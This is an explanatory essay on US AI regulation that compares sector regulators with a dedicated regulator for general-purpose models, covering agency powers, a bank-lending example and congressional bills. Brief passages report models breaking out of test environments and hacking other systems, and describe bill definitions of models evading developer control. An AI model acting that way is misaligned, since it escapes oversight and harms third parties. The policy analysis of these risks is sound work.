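# Sector regulators or a dedicated regulator for general-purpose AI

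## General-purpose models, sector regulators and how agencies get their powers

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into products in many sectors. The same model can draft the record of a medical visit, check a payment for a bank and help a student with an essay. In the United States, different federal agencies oversee medicine, banking and consumer products, under laws that Congress mostly wrote long before anyone could build such a model. This has led to a dispute over which institutions should regulate AI. The existing agencies, called sector regulators, could each regulate it within their own field. Congress could instead create one new regulator for AI, or have a central body share the work with the sector regulators.

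Much of the argument depends on facts about how a model gets from the company that trains it to the people it affects, and how an agency gets power over anyone.

### What makes a model general-purpose

Older AI systems mostly did one job. A bank that wanted to predict loan defaults would collect past loans, label each one as repaid or not, and train a system to reproduce the labels. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems task-specific and attributes their difference from general-purpose models to training. The developer of a general-purpose language model trains it to fill in missing words across enormous quantities of text, without a particular job in mind. The text itself supplies the correct answers. The model learns an internal representation of language that is useful for a very wide range of work. Another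 company can then adapt the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by writing instructions for it. The company can do this without knowing how the model was built, and the developer need not know what the company plans to use it for.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. American bills and state laws often cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and each bill or law sets its own definition.

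A general-purpose model is harder for a regulator to test than the loan system. An examiner can check the loan system by holding back some past loans and comparing its predictions with what the borrowers did, and a second examiner with the same data should get the same figure. A general-purpose model has no single task to check it against, so evaluators measure broad abilities instead, usually with sets of benchmark questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance in a real job "often quite tenuous". Fine-tuning then changes the model's behaviour. The same model may also raise a copyright claim, a libel claim and a worry about biological weapons, each of which belongs to a different body of law with its own experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model makes a poor target for regulation. That conclusion can be challenged, because some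 dangers may come with the model whatever anyone builds on it.

### From the developer to a hospital, a bank and a private user

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide the AI supply chain into four roles. The developer trains the model, and a deployer adapts it for some purpose. The user puts it to work, and the recipient feels the effects without having had any part in producing them. (The AI Act has different labels: its "provider" is the developer, and its "deployer" is what Reed and colleagues call the user.)

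OpenAI is an example of a developer. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for hospitals, and Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai were among the first to roll it out. A hospital can also get OpenAI's models indirectly. Companies such as Abridge and Ambience use an API, which lets one firm's software call another firm's model, to build tools that listen to a consultation and write up the notes. When a hospital uses Abridge's tool, Abridge is the deployer, the hospital is the user and the patient is the recipient.

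The bank BNY did the adapting itself, building an internal platform called Eliza. OpenAI (2025) reported that 20,000 employees were using it to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. More than 125 AI tools were in use, some for reviewing supplier contracts and others for validating payment instructions. OpenAI is describing its own customer, so the claims of time saved deserve some caution, but it is clear enough that BNY is both deployer and user. BNY also relies on more than one developer, as Fortune (2025) reported that Eliza also runs on Google's Gemini.

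Someone who uses ChatGPT at home deals directly with its developer, OpenAI, which had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). There is no hospital or bank in between with a compliance department and a licence it could lose. Users can ask about anything, including the medical and financial questions that professionals answer under supervision.

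The companies that build on general-purpose models for other organisations do not fit neatly into sectors either. Under an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, Tata Consultancy Services builds products on Claude for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector.

No one in the AI supply chain sees all of it. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their model's limits and typical failures but not how people will use it. Deployers customise the model and are close to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand their own work best but may not know about a weakness the developer found months earlier. Commercial secrecy is one reason this knowledge isn't shared. Another is that some faults arise only when several companies' components are combined, so no single supplier had anything to disclose. *AI Safety Evaluations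 Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary customer-service chatbot, in which one organisation supplies the model, a second hosts it, a third adds safeguards and company knowledge, and the customer's messages shape the result. Each generally sees and controls only its own part.

Suppose a note-taking tool leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's record. The cause might lie in the model, in the tool company's fine-tuning or in the hospital's settings. Under American product liability law, a component supplier is liable for harm if its component was defective or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the final product. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule depends on a court still being able to tell the component from the product. After fine-tuning, a court often can't do so, or can do so only at great expense.

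*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) began with 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. Coverage is densest around the large developers because the search started from them, and private deals are missing. The map is therefore weak evidence of how much the network depends on a few companies, but it does show that a large number of organisations, in many lines of business, are downstream of them.

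### How an agency gets its powers

The Constitution establishes no regulatory agencies. Congress creates them by statute and designs their structure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2021) explains. The Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that "an agency literally has no power to act" until Congress confers the power. The statute names a subject, such as medical devices, and the tools the agency may use to regulate it. Statutes vary in how much detail they include. LSU Law's *Enabling Legislation* contrasts the broad discretion of the National Institutes of Health over research grants with the Americans with Disabilities Act, whose text is a negotiated compromise that leaves agencies little discretion. At least in theory, Congress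 leaves more to the agency when the subject is technical.

An agency's usual powers include making rules, which it normally does by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final text that binds everyone it covers. It may also grant licences, so that a company needs permission before it sells a drug or opens a bank. It can inspect premises and demand records. When it finds a violation, it can order the company to stop and seek a penalty, although since 2024 defendants have had the right to a jury trial for certain civil penalties. Few agencies have all these powers. One that can punish deception after the fact, for example, may be unable to require a licence beforehand.

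Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can set aside an agency's action if it goes beyond the statute, skips a required procedure or lacks a reasoned explanation. Two doctrines matter especially for a new technology. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute; judges now decide the meaning themselves, though they may still find the agency's experience persuasive. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that wants to regulate a matter of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Ending deference may have a large effect in practice. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of appeals court cases in which agencies won about 77 percent of the time when judges applied the old deference and about 54 percent when they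 did not. Judges chose when to apply it, so the gap somewhat overstates the effect, but an agency that now stretches an old statute to cover AI models takes a bigger legal risk than it would have in 2023.

An agency faces much less legal risk when it does not act. Courts presume that a decision not to bring an enforcement case is up to the agency, and they usually decline to review it. A regulator that has power over some use of AI but does not use it will seldom have to defend that choice in court.

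Agencies also come in different forms. An executive agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency is outside the departments and has a single head who answers to the president. An office inside a department is under a cabinet secretary. Examples are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, which tests AI models and cannot issue binding orders. A multimember commission decides by vote, and its members usually come from both parties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats. The law let the president dismiss its members only for stated causes until the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026, which is described in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

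Four sector regulators come up again and again in the debate.

- The FDA decides whether drugs and many medical devices may go on sale, and oversees the safety of most food.
- The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair competition across most of the economy, under what Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) puts at some 80 statutes; its main statute exempts banks and airlines.
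- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in the Department of Transportation, certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines and runs air traffic control.
- A bank supervisor examines whether banks are sound and obey the law; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does this for national banks, and the Federal Reserve for some others, BNY among them.

The FDA, the Federal Reserve and the FTC may all be dealing with the same underlying model, but none of them regulates the model itself. The FDA may have authority over a tool that helps a doctor diagnose, the Federal Reserve can ask BNY how it controls Eliza, and the FTC can act if a developer deceives the public about its chatbot.

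### Whether to regulate, what to regulate, and who should do it

People who argue about AI regulation are often answering different questions. One is whether the government should regulate AI beyond the law that already applies to everyone. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023) is a short guide to the reasons for doing so and the kinds of intervention available.

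Another question is what to regulate. A rule can apply to the model. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it. A rule can also apply to the developer as a company, with duties to secure its computers, publish a safety plan or report accidents. Or it can apply to the use, as when a lender must give reasons for refusing credit, whatever software it relied on. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, written about a year after ChatGPT appeared, says three successive administrations had followed the principle of regulating uses and leaving the technology alone. Wang and colleagues also favour this approach, but allow an exception for severe and plausible risks that stem from the technology itself, where rules on uses are impractical and the benefits of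 a technical rule outweigh its harms.

The remaining question, and the subject here, is who should regulate. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* separates this from the question of what to regulate. The separation matters because the choice of regulator doesn't determine how strict the rules are. Congress could give sector regulators large budgets and severe rules to enforce, or create a dedicated regulator whose only job is to collect reports. Yet people often express a view about strictness as a view about institutions. "The existing agencies can handle it" may be a polite way of asking for no new rules, and "we need an FDA for AI" is mostly a demand for tough ones.

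The choice of regulator depends partly on what the law targets. If the law governs uses of AI, the agencies that know hospitals and banks are obvious candidates to regulate those uses. If it governs models or developers, no sector regulator is an obvious fit, so Congress has to assign the task. But Congress could also put the FTC in charge of models, or have a new agency write common rules for uses in every sector.

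### The three positions and where they part

The first position is that sector regulators should oversee AI in their own fields under existing law, gaining new powers only where a specific need arises. The second is that Congress should create a dedicated regulator, a body with binding powers whose main task is to oversee AI models or their developers. Bills now before Congress propose various forms of this. The third is that a central body should test models and handle issues common to all sectors, while sector regulators keep their authority over how AI is used in their fields.

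Their supporters disagree on these points:

- Whether rules on uses can contain the dangers of a model, including those that arise when a private person uses it outside any regulated sector.
- Whether existing statutes reach models and developers, or leave a jurisdictional gap, a risk that no agency has clear legal power to address.
- Whether scarce technical staff do more good together in one body or spread among people who know medicine, banking or flight.
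- Whether it costs more to coordinate many agencies or to merge their powers and redraw the boundaries.
- Whether one agency can both promote an industry and police its safety, a combination known as a dual mandate, which Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission.
- Which arrangement gives the regulated companies, or a president, the easier way to bend oversight to their own ends.

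## The case for leaving oversight to sector regulators

This position is the closest of the three to current US practice. The Obama administration held that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable" and wanted agencies to ask first whether their existing rules covered a new risk, as MacCarthy (2023) recounts in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*. The current White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, similarly advises Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. The framework is only a list of recommendations, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out, and it does not direct any agency to act.

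Supporters of the position seldom set out their argument in steps. Pieced together from their writings, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI harms people when someone uses it for something, so the law should regulate the use.
2. The agencies that oversee each field know those uses, and a new AI agency would not.
3. Most harmful uses of AI are already illegal.
4. A new agency would repeat work that others do, take years to set up and slow innovation.

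They conclude that Congress should leave oversight with the sector regulators and give them money, staff or extra powers where they fall short.

In May 2023, Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" rather than create a new one. Her article in The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, comes closest to making the whole case for sector regulators. She wrote it a week after testifying beside OpenAI's Sam Altman at a Senate hearing where others had called for a new agency. IBM sells AI to businesses, so it had a stake in the answer. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, an essay from the same period, argues against an agency that would approve AI systems before release, as the FDA approves drugs. The Federalist Society also published the essay but takes no position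 on the matter.

### Harm happens in use

Montgomery argues that AI's risk to society "occurs at the point where it touches people". On this view, the agency that regulates cars should also regulate the AI that drives them. TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue* reports that Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, similarly told a 2023 panel that the government should regulate outcomes, such as discrimination in hiring or housing, rather than models and algorithms.

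MacCarthy partly supports this position. He wants Congress to create a new regulator for social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology. It would oversee AI in those industries, as any sector regulator would, but would have no authority over the companies that supply general-purpose models. He leaves open whether another agency should have that authority.

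Some dangers do not start in any sector. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* lists the design of biological weapons and AI systems that take harmful action without meaningful human control. Defenders of sectoral oversight can reply that building a weapon is also a use of AI, and a criminal one. That reply is weaker for loss of control, because an AI system could cause harm without anyone choosing to use it harmfully.

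Even the White House framework treats the most capable models separately. It asks Congress to make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand those models and to plan for the concerns they raise. It also says states should not regulate AI development. If Congress followed all this advice and created no new body, some agencies would study how developers train models, but apparently none would regulate the training.

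### Sector agencies know the uses

Montgomery gives the example of the Federal Railroad Administration, which knows the railways in detail. A new AI agency would know nothing about them, so it would have no clear idea how to regulate AI on a train.

The Federalist Society essay makes a more careful version of this argument. Congress creates agencies to get specialised knowledge, so anyone proposing an AI agency has to say what its specialism would be. Some technical knowledge about how AI works is common to all its uses, and the essay concedes that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But judging how much risk to accept in policing takes different knowledge from judging it in music or gaming, and dozens of agencies already have that knowledge. An agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become "a shadow legislator".

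This is a strong argument against letting one agency decide how railways, hospitals and police forces may use AI. It is much weaker against an agency that oversees only the developers of models, because such an agency would mostly need technical knowledge. The sector agencies may know railways very well but know hardly anything about AI. Montgomery accepts this, and proposes more money for AI expertise in each agency and an "AI Center of Competence" that would advise them all but regulate no one. So on technical knowledge, she and the people who want a central body disagree mainly about whether it should have regulatory powers.

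### Most harmful uses are already illegal

Federal Trade Commission officials said in 2023 that existing law covers AI. MacCarthy quotes Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, saying that current law has no "AI carve-out", and Lina Khan, then the chair, saying "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." Laws against deceptive business practices apply to AI, as do laws against discrimination in credit, employment and housing. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, concludes that agencies need resources to enforce such laws more than they need new ones. It gives the example of cyber theft, which is a crime whatever tools the thief uses.

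Lee Tiedrich of Duke University, who spoke on the same panel as Shneiderman, answered that existing laws have gaps. For instance, they don't define what it means for an AI system to be fair or transparent. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Programmers take on technical debt when they patch old code to meet a deadline and each later change then takes more work. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the government does the same when it stretches laws Congress wrote for other industries and purposes, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

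Supporters of sectoral oversight can accept that gaps exist. Tiedrich herself suggested that agencies review what they can already do before Congress creates a regulator, and the Federalist Society essay proposes filling gaps by expanding the powers of agencies with experience in the field. A new AI statute would also become outdated. But filling gaps this way requires Congress to keep amending many separate laws, which Ramzanali and Lenhart complain it has not done for decades.

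### A bank that decides loans with a general-purpose model

Banking should be one of the strongest cases for sector regulators, because examiners visit banks regularly and have long experience with statistical models. Suppose a national bank with $200 billion in assets pays a developer for access to a general-purpose model and writes instructions for assessing personal loan applications. The model reads each applicant's payslips and bank statements, estimates whether the applicant will repay, and rejects the weakest applications without review by a loan officer. The bank's main supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

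If the bank had used an ordinary credit-scoring model, the examiner could start from guidance that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice, in which the bank checks the model's design and assumptions, generally before first use. The bank then compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did, and keeps watching for signs that it is getting worse.

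The agencies left generative AI, which includes models that write text, outside this guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", so simpler models get more detailed guidance. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, this leaves bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves. The guidance is not enforceable even for ordinary models, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model management. In the same month, the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models and promised, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

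On November 4 the OCC went some way towards filling the gap. It issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, including the systems that banks already use.) The framework covers credit decisions by name. With its help, an examiner could ask the bank:

- what exactly it has permitted the model to do, and where it has written this down;
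- what would follow if the model's decisions were wrong;
- whether a person approves each refusal, or only monitors the system and steps in when something looks odd;
- how it tests the model, checks on the developer, and would carry on lending if the model failed.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a model that refuses people credit on its own deserves close attention. This approach reflects the OCC's knowledge of banks, which supports the claim that sector regulators have relevant expertise.

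Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework gives examiners things to consider but sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks.

Today, then, the supervisor can demand mostly answers and records. Regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). If the answers reveal an unsafe practice or a broken law, the OCC can order the bank to correct the problem. But the OCC may learn little about the model itself. The April guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods from the bank, and still treats testing the product as sound practice. A bank that uses a model through an API is in much the same position, so the bank and its examiner would have to judge the model largely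 by its results.

Lending law adds some firmer duties. The bank must not discriminate, and it must tell a refused applicant the reasons. A fluent explanation written by the model may not give the real reasons. For a bank this large, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so this one loan has two federal supervisors.

Suppose a lender's model unintentionally turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* defines as harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The CFPB's regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed liability for disparate impact until a new rule removed it on July 21, 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation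 B* (2026) reports that the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence is unlikely to exist when nobody intended the model to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the OCC has also deleted references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

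A mortgage applicant would have more protection, because disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). Whether this harmful use of AI is "already illegal" therefore depends on the type of loan, the state and the year.

Defenders of the sectoral approach can fairly say that the bank regulators have powers but have chosen to use them lightly. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners have tools they could use now to make sure these systems operate safely. Regulators were stepping up their efforts on AI by October, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

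State attorneys general have asked Congress for stricter oversight of AI, while federal agencies spent much of the year placing AI agents outside their guidance, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. But a dedicated AI regulator under the same administration might not have been any stricter.

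### Duplication, delay and slower innovation

Montgomery predicts that a new agency would take years to create and would add "another layer of red-tape" where agencies' powers already overlap. In *Free to Prosper*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends "No Department of AI" and expects such a department to slow the technology down. The Federalist Society essay says this might happen because developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many formal audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. The essay also warns of regulatory capture, with today's leading companies shaping the rules to burden their rivals.

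Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases tactical advice on the same worry. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, he observes that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. He sees an opening for a light law that addresses core concerns. Writing in the Washington Examiner, he warns against rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits.

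Creating a new agency would delay oversight, because it would need a statute, a budget, staff and rules before it could act. Existing agencies can also be slow. Bank regulators did not replace their guidance from 2011 until April 2026.

The argument that a dedicated regulator would duplicate existing work is weaker, because sector regulators also duplicate each other's work. In banking alone, three federal regulators issued joint guidance in 2026, and the OCC later added a framework. Between the two, an umbrella group for the state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI, as Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Supporters would answer that banks and hospitals should have different rules, which is true for lending decisions but less true for basic tests on a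 model that both may use.

A sector regulator that made developers wait for approval would slow innovation as much as a new agency with the same power. Londono's advice is also about how strict the law should be, not who should enforce it.

### Has the United States ever regulated a general-purpose technology?

The Federalist Society essay also argues from history, claiming that no American agency has ever been put in charge of a general-purpose technology such as computers, software or consumer electronics. The country has instead relied on the courts, consumer protection, rules for particular applications, and competition.

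Electricity, perhaps the best-known general-purpose technology, has dedicated regulators, but they do not regulate everything people do with it. State commissions were regulating the prices and service of electric companies by the early twentieth century. The Federal Power Act of 1935 put interstate transmission and wholesale sales of power under the Federal Power Commission. Its successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, still oversees them, and since a 2005 law it has also approved mandatory reliability standards for the grid. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, however, handles dangerous appliances such as faulty toasters.

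The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that supports the White House framework, argues against treating all AI alike, which it compares to regulating power generation and toasters "under the same rulebook". The institute is right that the two need different rules, but the United States has rules for each. If a general-purpose model resembles the power supply and a loan tool resembles the toaster, the analogy suggests one regulator for models and others for uses. The analogy is limited, however. Legislators regulated electric companies largely because they were local monopolies that could overcharge, which is a different concern from the safety of AI models.

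The claim mostly holds for computers. In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into whether it should regulate data processing over telephone lines, and in 1971 it decided not to. The commission does limit the radio interference that computers cause, and the Commerce Department controls exports of the most powerful chips.

Software has no general regulator either, with one exception. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence. The government controlled the software because of what it could do, regardless of the customer. The control applied only to exports, so Americans could write and use the same software at home.

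A more accurate version of the claim is that no federal agency has ever regulated computers or software as a whole. If that is true, a dedicated AI regulator would depart from American practice, but that alone would not make it a mistake. One would also have to show that the country did well without a regulator for computers and software, and that AI models resemble them in the ways that matter.

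Many people would agree that computing did well without a dedicated regulator, given how the industry grew. Ramzanali and Lenhart disagree, blaming the failure to regulate search engines, app stores and data brokers for concentrated markets and secretive companies. The comparison between computers and general-purpose AI is also doubtful. An early computer did nothing useful until someone wrote a program for a particular purpose, whereas a general-purpose model can already do many things when it is released, including some its developer never planned.

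Timing weakens the precedent further. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, whereas Congress did not put interstate power sales under a federal regulator until 1935, 53 years after Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that the governance of many past technologies evolved as regulators experimented and industry adapted.

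## The case for a dedicated AI regulator

People who want a dedicated regulator can accept much of the case for sector regulators. They can agree that bank examiners should decide how a bank may use AI to make loans, and that railway inspectors should deal with AI on trains. Their complaint is that no agency is in charge of the model that the bank and the railway may both be using. The argument has four premises:

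1. Some risks come from the model itself, whichever company uses it.
2. Judging those risks takes skills that few people have.
3. Someone in government must be answerable for them.
4. Sector regulators cannot order a developer to change a model or withhold it.

Supporters conclude that Congress should give one body this job, along with the power to issue such orders.

### How well the premises hold up

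Events in 2026 strengthened the first premise. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complains that companies write their own rules while their "models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Rules for banks and hospitals would not have helped, because the developers were still testing these models and no bank or hospital was using them.

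The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, defines the risks fairly precisely. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists three. The first is a model that helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by giving them assistance they couldn't get publicly. The second is a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The argument that building a weapon is also a use of AI does not apply to a model that escapes its developer's control.

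One argument for a dedicated regulator is that AI experts are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger CAISI, which it says would need special hiring powers and competitive pay to attract leading researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan for private assessors to check models. It counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent. With so few companies to examine, one strong team seems better than a few specialists in each of a dozen agencies. But this only supports putting the experts together, which Montgomery's "AI Center of Competence" would also do.

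A dedicated regulator could hire the best experts available and still not know whether to approve a model. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but can't yet say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

The third premise is mostly political. Suppose someone uses a model to attack a city's water supply. Congress could summon the heads of several agencies, and each could truthfully say that the model was outside their agency's remit, which the head of a dedicated regulator could not say. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Adam Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, cites social media as a warning, writing that Congress failed there by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. Courts can also hold a developer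 responsible for harm, but usually only after it has happened.

The bank that decides loans with a general-purpose model is the clearest example of the fourth premise. If the OCC found the model unsafe for lending, it could order the bank to stop using it, but the developer could still sell the same model to hospitals and offer it to the public. The FTC's power over deception would not close this gap, because a developer can sell a dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

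If all four premises are true, some public body needs power over developers. Congress could give that power to the FTC, so the case for a dedicated regulator is a practical one. The FTC has many other laws to enforce and may give AI models low priority, since its leaders can be judged a success whatever happens with AI. The leaders of a dedicated regulator would be judged on how well they regulate AI.

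### From certified algorithms to an AI commission

In 2016, the lawyer Matthew Scherer's paper "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" proposed a statute creating an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could sell uncertified systems but would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the systems caused even if the companies had been careful. They would have only limited liability for certified systems. The agency could therefore influence developers without having the power to ban any system.

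Andrew Tutt, also a lawyer, went further in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the source of the phrase in the R Street essay's title. He proposed an agency that would sort algorithms into classes, set standards and require disclosure. For the most dangerous classes, companies would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective before selling it. Drugs were a natural comparison because doctors rely on trials to prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

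The comparison with the FDA fits the systems Tutt had in mind, such as self-driving cars, better than general-purpose models. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and the company runs its trials on patients who have them. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, so a regulator would have to test for dangers instead of checking that the model does its job. Most of the bills now in Congress take roughly that approach.

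Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, also wanted a new agency in his Brookings article on the three challenges of AI regulation, but he worried that old-fashioned regulation would be too slow for AI. The agency he proposed would identify risks, have companies help draft codes of conduct, and then enforce the codes.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw the review of federal regulations in the Obama White House, also endorsed a dedicated AI regulator in September 2026. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) urges Congress to create a commission immediately because of current risks and growing public worry. He calls his 16 notes on its design "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative".

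Sunstein would prefer a commission of five members, including a chair, to a single head like the Environmental Protection Agency's, because a group deliberates more and brings more points of view to the top of the agency. In principle, he would also make the commission independent to reduce political pressure, but he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to do so after the Supreme Court's recent decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president could instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, but Sunstein thinks it could still matter.

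He is fairly firm that the commission should have the following powers:

- to investigate and find facts;
- to require regular disclosures and reports from AI companies, with safeguards;
- to make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act;
- to impose civil penalties, subject to review by the courts;
- to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats;
- to exchange information with similar bodies abroad, in consultation with officials such as the Secretary of State.

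The emergency power may be the most important of these. An agency can already skip public comment on a rule when it has good cause, but Sunstein would rather have Congress grant the power explicitly, probably with judicial review. That seems wise now that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Sunstein suggests other provisions only as possibilities. The law might require the commission to consult the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of State and the White House budget office in certain cases. It might require a report on AI's dangers within 90 days, perhaps with a classified version. It might require the commission to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules, with a sentence or two on how to do so. Sunstein is unsure whether AI companies should fund the commission and whether it should license them.

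Sunstein's notes leave open whether the commission would license models. This is an important question because a commission that can refuse a licence decides whether a model reaches the market at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the first agency he cites as a precedent, licenses every commercial reactor in the country. His notes also don't say which companies the commission would cover, what the sector regulators would still do, or what would happen to state laws.

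Another of his precedents, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took up its main powers a year after Congress passed the law creating it in July 2010, with staff and duties transferred from existing agencies. An AI commission could similarly take over staff from CAISI. The Bureau's example suggests that Montgomery was right to expect a delay but may have overestimated it.

### The designs in Congress

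Most of the bills in Congress would put the regulator inside a department. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, and colleagues from both parties introduced the oldest of those compared here, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine frontier models for weapons and cyber risks before release. The bill lapsed weeks later, when that Congress ended.

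Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed putting AI testing in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a partly classified testing programme there. The software company ObjectSecurity explains that developers could not release a covered system without meeting the programme's obligations, and that violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The ban seems to depend on whether the developer cooperates, so a model with alarming test results could apparently still go on sale.

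The programme partly postpones the choice of institution. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the plan could include licensing, a new agency or even nationalisation. The two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

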